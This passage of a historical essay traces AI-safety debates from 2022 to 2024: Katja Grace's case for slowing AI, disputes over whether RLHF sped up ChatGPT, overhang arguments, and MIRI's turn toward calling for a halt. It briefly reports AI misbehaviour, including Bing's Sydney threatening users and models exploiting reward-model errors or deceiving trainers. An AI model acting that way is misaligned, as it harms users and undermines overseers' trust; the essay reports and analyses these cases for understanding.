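Grace replied to those who thought technology unstoppable that people decline to pursue valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about half a million people a year. Hardly anyone clones humans or edits their genes, even though a country that did might gain an advantage. No treaty was needed for this restraint, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming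 noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases are good evidence that restraint is possible but much weaker evidence that it is wise, since the ban on vaccine trials may have led to a great many deaths. They also differ in ways that matter for AI. One reader pointed out that countries had obstructed nuclear power while continuing to build nuclear weapons. If they treated AI similarly, they would lose many of its benefits and keep its dangers. Another reader thought that genetically modified crops had been easy for governments to restrict because they were new, while fossil fuels were hard to restrict because the whole economy already ran on them. On that view, people who wanted to slow AI should have started before businesses depended on it.

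Grace doubted that convincing people was as hard as her friends assumed. In her survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. She had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and mentioned a make-up artist who ranted about it at length. An effective altruist replied that their own friends and family thought they were crazy. Grace also guessed, without much evidence, that winning over the ten most important lab leaders might be enough for a decent delay.

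Even a short delay seemed worthwhile to her. An extra year would give safety researchers more time to work and politics more time to change, and she recalled how fast people had changed their minds about the coronavirus in February 2020. She was not worried that ignorant regulators would write bad rules, because bad rules usually slow things down too. That answer works only for someone who wants a broad slowdown. Rules that hampered safety research or careful companies more than the rest could do harm.

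### Is it really an arms race?

Grace gave the most attention to the fear of losing to Facebook or China. She compared the game people usually have in mind when they call AI an arms race with two others. In each game, two sides have ten units of wealth each, and building costs one unit. In the ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes everything the other side has. In what she called the suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. The mixed game has a 50 per cent chance of being a suicide race and is otherwise an ordinary arms race, so its payoffs are the averages of the other two.

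| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 per cent chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |
| Only one builds | builder +9, other −10 | builder −11, other −10 | builder −1, other −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. In the suicide race, building is always worse, so having a rival is no reason to hurry. In the mixed game, each side does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, building loses 6 units and holding back loses 10. If the rival holds back, building loses 1 unit and holding back loses nothing. Two sides that trust each other can therefore both rationally stop.

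Under her payoffs, the game also changes with the chance of disaster, *p*. A side that builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p* units, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If the rival is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each side should do what the other does.

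Grace warned that the numbers are invented and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. Suppose extinction is a loss of 1,000 units. Then neither side should be the first to build if the risk is above about 0.9 per cent. But the 90 per cent threshold stays the same, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Someone who expects the rival to build regardless therefore still has a reason to race, and a rival who thinks the risk is tiny will build regardless. The table thus supports talking to competitors more than it supports stopping alone.

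She addressed the case of a rival who will not stop with a second, more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. She chose assumptions that seem to favour racing. An unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the opponent has somewhat worse values and puts all its effort into speed, and a side that puts everything into safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of winning. But half of the benefit of that side's safety work reaches the opponent. The best choice in this case is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as possible is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely.

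Grace accepted that the answer can change if a different share reaches the opponent. She wanted to show only that the right speed is not obvious. Her simpler point against Alexander's comparison of 2040 and 2044 is that a win by the more careful company does not help if that company has no working alignment method, in which case the four years would be worth having.

On China, she objected to how people used the word "we". A strategist who says that "we" cannot slow down because China would not is usually speaking for the United States. But if America would accept a mutual slowdown, she argued, China is in an excellent position to propose one, and somebody could tell China that. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Around a hundred replied, and it had felt much like writing to Americans. A friendly exchange with researchers is not an agreement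 between governments, but the idea of a mutual slowdown has since become more respectable. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report that called for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, which would spread development that might take a single year over perhaps a decade.

Several readers thought Grace's games left out how AI is built. A lab repeatedly decides whether to make a model slightly better than the last, rather than deciding once whether to create a superintelligence. Each improvement usually brings profit and kills nobody, and the lab does not know which one will be fatal. If ninety-nine labs think the next step is too dangerous and one does not, that one can still take it. Grace had compared avoiding deadly AI to avoiding eating sand, which everybody manages without a treaty because nobody wants to do it, but the comparison fails if the steps before the fatal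 one are rewarding.

### Fear and loyalty

Grace also rejected the word "defecting" for campaigns against faster AI. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had written that a push for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." Yudkowsky had worried about alienating the top labs by spreading fear. Grace answered that most AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world either, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger it. In her view, if the companies might retaliate, people should say "we might get punished" rather than suggest that they would deserve it.

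Richard Ngo later described the fear in *What just happened?*. While writing it, he returned to an earlier LessWrong post on criticising the labs by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, and found that he had given it a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. He thinks he did so because he was "scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", and he is now horrified at how sycophantic he had been. He says that the community was extremely afraid of publicly criticising powerful people and gave Altman the benefit of the doubt for years.

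The vote did happen, but he reconstructed his motive years later, after he had turned against the labs. He also joined OpenAI in 2021. His testimony is still valuable because it doesn't flatter him and because he describes something he did, while most of the evidence is people's guesses about one another. He may understate how much people discussed the subject before ChatGPT. He counts very few discussions, but there were the 2021 thread about OpenAI, the forum post asking why people weren't "freaking out", and then lc's post and Alexander's essay.

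Other people noticed the same habit in themselves. One effective altruist recalled criticising a practice at the labs in a private conversation and feeling obliged to add that it did not make Altman, or Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, evil. The criticism was so minor that the writer had since forgotten it. When Akash posted *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter urged the movement to "set aside our all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

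Friendly relations did not rule out open disagreement. When OpenAI published its alignment plan, Yudkowsky and Soares thought the approach was wrong. Rob Bensinger explained on their behalf that they still wanted to "broadcast strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish its plan, and they challenged DeepMind and Anthropic to do the same. MIRI's leaders were willing to criticise a lab's ideas and even its existence, but at this stage they asked OpenAI for a better plan and did not organise opposition to the company.

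The fear of alienating people had some basis. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch recalls that many safety advocates were incredibly rude to Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, between about 2015 and 2020. Critch thinks LeCun's views on the danger later became much less thoughtful, and he partly blames those advocates. This single case is weak evidence, especially since LeCun had his own reasons to defend his field.

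More recent evidence suggests that many people inside the labs do not regard talk of slowing down as an attack. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of the leading labs signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development at the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the employees signed after seeing AI advance much further, and the letter did not ask them to think of their own work as shameful, so it cannot show how they would have reacted to a campaign like lc's in 2022.

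### Shah's objections and Habryka's second thoughts

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, read a draft of Grace's essay and gave two main reasons, apart from feasibility, for his scepticism about slowing AI. He thought a delay would create an overhang, meaning unused room for progress that a later, more dangerous system could suddenly take up. He also expected the burden to fall on careful companies. If a worried public demanded limits on computing power for AGI companies, the limits might restrict labs with safety teams but not competitors who say they don't believe in AGI and are only building powerful tools. His own time was also limited, and he thought he could do more good by getting developers to use good alignment techniques.

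Shah's second objection applies Alexander's worry about shame to law, where it is weaker. Unlike shame, a law can apply to anyone who uses more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the company calls its product. The objection is stronger against voluntary restraint, the only kind lc's proposed organisation could have obtained.

Another reader thought Grace was assuming support that did not exist. In this reader's view, most policymakers who had heard the arguments found them too speculative to outweigh the gains from AI, and the most powerful staff at the labs were eager to race. The reader therefore thought it would be easier to ask companies for safety research, or for access to test their models, than to ask them to stop, and that better evidence of danger would make every later request more likely to succeed. Others argued over gain-of-function research, which makes viruses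 more dangerous in order to study them. Governments still funded it after the pandemic, and some took this as a bad sign for AI. An optimist replied that the US government had already placed costly restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and had done nothing on that scale about viruses.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later reviewed Grace's essay and called it one of the most important posts of 2022. He thought most of its arguments were good. Around the time it appeared, he and many others changed their strategies, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. His best guess was that the essay had been very influential. But ChatGPT had come out three weeks earlier and would probably have changed many minds without it, so the timing does not show how much the essay contributed.

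Habryka now gave himself some credit for having hesitated when he first read a draft. People around him who tried to slow AI often did so in ways that seemed to him more rhetorical than honest. He believes technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually strong reason, such as extinction. But the arguments he saw winning support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance, and anyone who found those sufficient would also have to oppose much other technology. He was tempted to ally with people who held such views, and thought it was probably right to do so, but found it hard to be in an alliance without starting to confuse his allies' beliefs with his own.

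Grace had recommended stigma and popular pressure partly because they work even when people do not understand the details. Habryka complained about that same property, because a movement that cares about clear reasoning gives something up when it uses such pressure. By the time of his review, he feared it was too late for a sane discussion of how much to give up, because the argument had moved into public campaigning.

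### Why did people hold back?

The explanation with the most direct evidence is pessimism about whether opposing the labs was feasible. Byrnes, Alexander and the former opponent in lc's thread all gave this reason at the time, as Yudkowsky had in his June list. A commenter remembered wishing aloud to Yudkowsky, in July 2021, that they could make capabilities research embarrassing, and thought he had replied that human psychology does not work that way. The commenter now disagrees, because genetically engineering humans is embarrassing in our society but might easily have been glamorous. People who revised their beliefs, such as the former opponent in lc's thread, also revised their strategies, as one would expect if those beliefs had been holding them back.

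But Grace complained that people had reached this pessimism without much thought. Her friends raised a new objection each time one was answered, like someone who doesn't want to go to the beach and keeps finding another errand. This suggests they had some further motive, though it doesn't show what it was. Not everyone behaved this way. Researchers in AI governance had been working on coordination for years, and when Critch wrote that it had felt "fraught to even suggest" cooperating with people outside LessWrong, one of them replied indignantly that their entire field was founded on the idea.

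Friendship with the labs is the best-supported of the other motives. Ngo admitted acting on it, and Alexander defended it as a strategy. The loyalty people described was often a calculation that good relations would be useful later, which makes this motive hard to separate from the question of feasibility. Someone who believes that only the labs can make AI safe will try not to offend them, and will also have friends there.

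The evidence that career interests played a part is mostly circumstantial. Shah and Ngo worked at labs when slowing down was under discussion, and a researcher who had left OpenAI said in 2021 that conflicts of interest kept people quiet. One commenter on Grace's essay claimed that some people could lose their jobs merely for associating with opponents of AI research, and that for some of them it would amount to treason, but refused to give details. Lab salaries cannot be the whole explanation, because MIRI's staff did not depend on them and had not campaigned against the labs either.

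Libertarian instincts seem to have mattered less than a love of technology. A reader of Grace's essay thought that many people in AI safety were uncomfortable with politics and had a very low opinion of what governments can do. Alexander plainly felt that discomfort but was prepared to accept heavy regulation if it would help. The attachment to technology was stronger. Even Soares had wanted humanity to build AGI eventually, and Grace listed several private hopes that a slowdown would disappoint, including that a friendly superintelligence might arrive in time to save people now alive from dying of old age. Someone who had called for a slowdown in 2020, and found little support among rationalists or effective altruists, had also concluded that most of them wanted the future AI could bring.

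## 2023: did alignment research help produce ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained users faster than any earlier consumer product. Until then, people who asked whether the rationalists had sped up AI had mostly looked at their introductions, their money and their reluctance to oppose the labs. ChatGPT turned attention to their research, because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that several of its developers had hoped would help make AI safe.

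### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to continue text from the internet. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. RLHF trains the model to give answers that people prefer. The method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down what makes it good.

Developers first collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. They then train a second neural network, called the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. *B-Pref* (2021) sets out the usual formula, in which the probability that a person will prefer the first of two answers, with scores *a* and *b*, is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead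 of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for human raters and can score far more answers than they have time to read.

The weakness of RLHF is that the reward model only estimates what people like, and people may like a wrong answer. A language model trained too hard against this estimate learns to exploit its errors. Christiano, who did as much as anyone to develop RLHF, expected such failures and wanted to work on fixing them.

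### From video games to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used the method to teach programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips showing a program's behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what it did, and could teach it a complicated new behaviour with about an hour of their time. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike (then at DeepMind) and their co-authors Dario Amodei and Shane Legg were all worried about AGI.

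Christiano had wanted to move on to language models by the first half of 2018, but an early prototype did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and was also motivated by safety, built a larger team that finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which used RLHF to train models to write summaries. Yudkowsky approved of one part of that work, in which the researchers expected the method to break down if they pushed it too far and measured how much it did.

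OpenAI then applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the models. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers that people have written, and then used RLHF.

Meanwhile John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Schulman had some sympathy for safety work but mainly researched reinforcement learning. According to Ngo in *What just happened?*, Schulman presented WebGPT partly as an alignment project, because a model that could look things up might be more honest. This helped attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton. Another OpenAI employee remembers telling everyone involved that the argument was obviously bad.

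Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code as well as techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who had been on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This account is second-hand, but the researcher was in a position to know.

Safety researchers did not invent the language models themselves. The transformer came from Google, and GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. But Amodei pushed to make the later models much larger, partly for the sake of alignment. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model people could give feedback to and discuss human values with. Irving recalled that his colleagues had struggled to make the models follow instructions and then decided to make them stronger. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling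 up GPT-2.

### Christiano's defence

By January 2023 Christiano had left OpenAI to work on theory. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he gave three main reasons for standing by his earlier work.

He thought researchers needed RLHF before they could try anything more ambitious. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it toward the actions they judge best. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this would need far too much human labour, so they had no interest in whether it would also fail for deeper reasons. RLHF showed that the amount of labour was manageable. More ambitious schemes, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, need the same methods. He also thought researchers would learn more from studying how RLHF failed than from arguing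 about it in advance.

He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, that companies could fix many obvious faults by cruder methods, and that somebody would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who sped AI up the most between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a per cent over those years, or perhaps a few days.

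His third reason was that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated what language models could do, invested less for a while, and then caught up in a rush.

Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and similar schemes to start working on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. As a result, most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3. He acknowledged that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods better suited to small models. This considerably weakens his first reason, because developing RLHF early is worth less if the research that builds on it can't be done until years later.

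### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka replied first. He found it hard to see how Christiano could call RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He remembered people, including Christiano, answering that it probably wouldn't, because otherwise companies would already be working on it.

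Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try. People had also not noticed how good the underlying models had become since 2020. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, and that the gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do would have closed by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

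The two men disagreed less once they defined their terms. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought that the money ChatGPT attracted was more likely than most AI investment to go towards AGI, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect, and so at least a month, to RLHF.

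These numbers are guesses, and they leave out part of what worried Habryka. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the labs already leading, and he expected regulation to be much harder to achieve with both companies committed to AI.

### What did InstructGPT's raters prefer?

In his 2026 history, Ngo sides with Habryka. His main evidence is that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. It is hard to call RLHF unimportant if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

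But Christiano had claimed that supervised training would have done nearly as well as RLHF, and this result does not test that claim. The small model had been through both supervised training and RLHF, and Ouyang and colleagues report that it beat the larger model, plain GPT-3, which had been through neither. Its win therefore shows the combined effect of the two. Ngo wrongly adds, in a note inserted in his quotation, that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. The same chart does include a supervised version with 175 billion parameters, but as the baseline for measuring every model.

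The paper's other main figures have the same limitation. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points, but only 71 per cent of the time when the researchers put a few examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt. Since 50 per cent would be a tie, the examples removed about two-fifths of InstructGPT's advantage. This gives some support to Christiano's view that cruder methods can do a lot.

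Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, raised a different problem. OpenAI had trained the models to please its raters, so the models had probably adapted too closely to those raters' tastes, and other users might have seen a smaller improvement. Ngo mentioned this in a footnote and said it made little difference to his argument. When a reader asked why, he conceded that it could plausibly greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still found it suspicious that Christiano, who had worked on InstructGPT, did not discuss the result and did not mention ChatGPT in the original version of his defence.

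Two other OpenAI models allow a more direct comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on its own models' answers that raters had scored highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and released it only days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. A programmer who had used both almost every working day noticed a much bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to 002 than from 002 to 003. But another user, who had found 002's conversation unimpressive in small Turing tests, thought on the day ChatGPT came out that it was plainly better. Nobody in the discussion knew what else OpenAI had changed between 002 and 003. Even the supervised alternative relied on human feedback, because 002 learned partly from answers that people had rated.

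Habryka found support in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that supervised training did not produce a product a company could sell. However, Gwern also thought Microsoft had done the training badly. Another commenter agreed, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it.

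Both men could be partly right, judging by Sydney. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about its worst answers as well as its average ones, but the comparisons Christiano relied on mostly measured the average. RLHF may have improved ordinary answers only modestly while making embarrassing ones much rarer. Hassabis, who had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, later said of DeepMind's models, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

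### Would someone else have done it?

Habryka pointed out that, apart from Anthropic, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Christiano answered that Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without help from him. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument might have stopped him.

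Habryka had overlooked DeepMind, but its history gives little support to Christiano's argument. According to Ngo, who draws on his own time there, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI around 2018 expected it to come from agents learning in simulated worlds. A secretive team founded by Legg was building a huge virtual game in which agents would hunt and eat one another. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and, according to Mallaby, persuaded his new colleagues that they were already behind in a race. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as a way to improve alignment. Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

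Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, so speeding them up was good. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, because people who feared reinforcement learning should not have pioneered RLHF. His reason seems insufficient, because a model that learns mostly from human writing and gets some reinforcement learning at the end might still be safer than one that learns everything by pursuing rewards.

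Anthropic's first paper described training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so the researchers were creating the thing they proposed to align. Anthropic then built its own RLHF assistant, a forerunner of its chatbot Claude, and later replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from other AI models. But Ngo credits the company for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

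By the end of 2022, three labs had built something like ChatGPT, and people who worried about AGI had played a large part at each. Any one of them could truthfully say that somebody else would have done the work, but that person would usually have been another safety researcher. So Christiano can be right that his own work made a difference of only days, while the community as a whole might still have had a much larger effect. One commenter on Ngo's history, who was mostly defending the safety researchers, put the upper limit of that effect at two to four years but did not explain how they arrived at that range.

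Once ChatGPT succeeded, other companies would have copied it no matter who had built it, but someone had to build it first. Christiano himself thought the strongest case against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models at all, and that RLHF mattered less.

### When does an overhang make speed safer?

According to the overhang argument, which Shah had also used against slowing AI, work on RLHF brings powerful AI closer but makes progress slower when AI is nearly dangerous. Christiano expects people to do most of the useful safety work in that period, because they will be able to study systems that actually deceive their trainers or exploit their rewards. He would also prefer the most powerful AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a company that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

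An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose better chips would let labs improve AI by one level a year. At level 8, AI is advanced enough for researchers to study the real dangers, and at level 10 it can take over. In the first case, labs make each improvement as soon as the chips allow it. In the second, they stop at level 5, then start catching up in year 10 at four levels a year. In the third, they don't hold back, but their products attract so much money that the pace doubles after level 4.

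| Case | Reaches level 8 | Reaches level 10 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs use everything at once | year 8 | year 10 | 24 months |
| Labs hold back, then catch up | year 10¾ | year 11¼ | 6 months |
| Early products attract investment | year 6 | year 7 | 12 months |

Compared with the first case, holding back gains 15 months overall but loses 18 of the months near the danger, which matter most, so Christiano could reasonably oppose it. Compared with the third, it gains more than four years and loses only six of those months. His argument is therefore strongest if the pace is set by something that early progress cannot change, such as the supply of chips. It also requires that labs could catch up quickly after a delay, and that people would use the extra months near the danger well.

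ChatGPT drew a great deal of money into AI, including chips, which put the first of these conditions in doubt. Defenders can answer that the investment boom would have come whenever the race started, and would have been steeper if it had come later. Another commenter thought the world was already making advanced chips about as fast as it could, so more money would not produce many more.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects more broadly that the argument can excuse speeding up anything. Each person works to remove one limit on progress, assuming that some other limit will restrain it. Christiano used the argument to defend RLHF, more investment in AI agents and greater public awareness of what AI could do. Altman told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip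 factories, which would have increased the overhang. If people concerned about safety find a reason to remove every limit, none will remain to slow the later stages. Ngo treats this as one example of a wider failure, in which people reason their way into the opposite of what they intended.

Ngo also argues that the chip supply may not limit AI. Many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If that happens, Ngo argues, the work people did to use up spare hardware will only have brought it closer. He doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks that people who do can no longer defend that work.

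One reader replied that this misunderstands the argument. Even if AI improves itself only through software, it will improve more slowly with fewer chips, and there will be fewer chips if it starts earlier. This is a good answer to Ngo's claim that the two ideas contradict each other. But another reader thought AI would probably start improving itself while investment in hardware was growing fastest, before labs had used up the spare computing power. If so, the people who tried to use it up chose almost the worst possible time. Someone who used to find the argument extremely convincing conceded that recent events counted against it, since four more years of chips improving at the ordinary rate would probably not have made the later rush much faster.

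### A reply from Anthropic

In August 2026 Sam Marks, signing himself Sam, wrote a long reply to Ngo in which he said he led Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Scalable oversight means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. His profile at the training programme MATS, *Sam Marks*, lists the team as Cognitive Oversight. Marks thought he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and agreed that if those choices had made things worse, he should rethink his own career.

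Marks said it was basically inevitable that useful alignment research would help companies sell AI. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are failures to do what the user wants, and a method that solves a deeper alignment problem will probably fix some of those faults too. If he is right, critics who call developing RLHF a mistake would have to show that it did more harm than good, not just that it made ChatGPT more valuable.

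He listed benefits that he thought Ngo had more or less assumed to be negligible. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can also help with work that is hard to check automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaved. He thought safety researchers deserved some of the credit, partly because they had favoured building AI from language models. He also defended RLHF as a scientific baseline. If an AI trained through debates gives better answers, researchers need to know whether ordinary human feedback would have done as well. But he said that, in retrospect, the overhang arguments were bad or half-baked.

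Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but thought this was mostly luck. He also said that nobody could reliably work out what would have happened without the research. That caution applies to Marks, who did not measure the benefits, and equally to anyone who says the research did net harm. Marks has an interest in the answer, since he does this kind of work for a living. He nevertheless advised people who want to improve the world against trying to speed up their favourite lab. He also admitted that safety researchers who work on a lab's products often do jobs that the lab could give to people with no particular interest in safety.

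Another commenter turned that last point into an objection, arguing that companies will eventually fix any fault that hurts sales, so safety researchers who fix it early bring forward more capable AI and leave less time for problems that nobody is paid to solve. A reader answered that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being alarming enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. If safety researchers leave such faults to the companies, the reader said, the companies may do just enough to keep selling.

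## 2023 to 2024: MIRI turns from research to calling for a halt

ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, made advanced AI a common topic of conversation. Later that month, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause, according to Fortune (2023). They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture.

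*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Meanwhile, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the labs did not agree to it quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or take existing products off the market. The signatories, who worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation, were the kind of mixed coalition that made Habryka uneasy. The letter eventually gathered almost 32,000 signatures, but the labs did not pause.

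### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky did not sign. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought they could easily need another thirty to make superintelligence safe.

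Yudkowsky therefore wanted governments to stop all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for their armed forces. They would shut down large clusters of GPUs and track every GPU sold. They would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only for biology, and not on text from the internet, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

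If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should also accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some critics accused him of calling for violence, or for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

He replied in notes over the next two days. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the treaty's downsides so that people could judge whether it was worth it. He opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He was concerned that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after other countries bombed its data centre with conventional weapons. He wanted those countries to announce well in advance that they would strike anyway, because he thought both world wars had started through a lack of clarity about such intentions.

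Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for striking a country that had not signed. This is a precedent for only part of his proposal, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He also acknowledged that the allies would need to make their threat clear even if they were wrong about the danger from AI. In that case they would be risking nuclear war needlessly.

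On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* shared a clip of the article coming up at a White House press briefing. One thought things were going a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier. Another was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. Others later wondered whether he could have made the same point in words that were harder to mock. Yudkowsky wrote, "I expect that we all die," and did not expect governments to do what he asked.

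### MIRI's new strategy

MIRI as an organisation adopted the same aim. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, who had replaced Soares as its head when Soares became president, explained the change. MIRI would try to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious users. It would also explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support this policy. It would continue some research, including on alignment, but expected to give research a lower priority.

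MIRI had less hope in alignment research partly because its own project had failed and partly because it thought the rest of the field was avoiding the main difficulties. Some of its staff were also more impressed than they had expected to be by GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT, and now found it more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away. One researcher's forecast of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6.

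MIRI had grown more hopeful about governments because people took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that Bourgon attended that year by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

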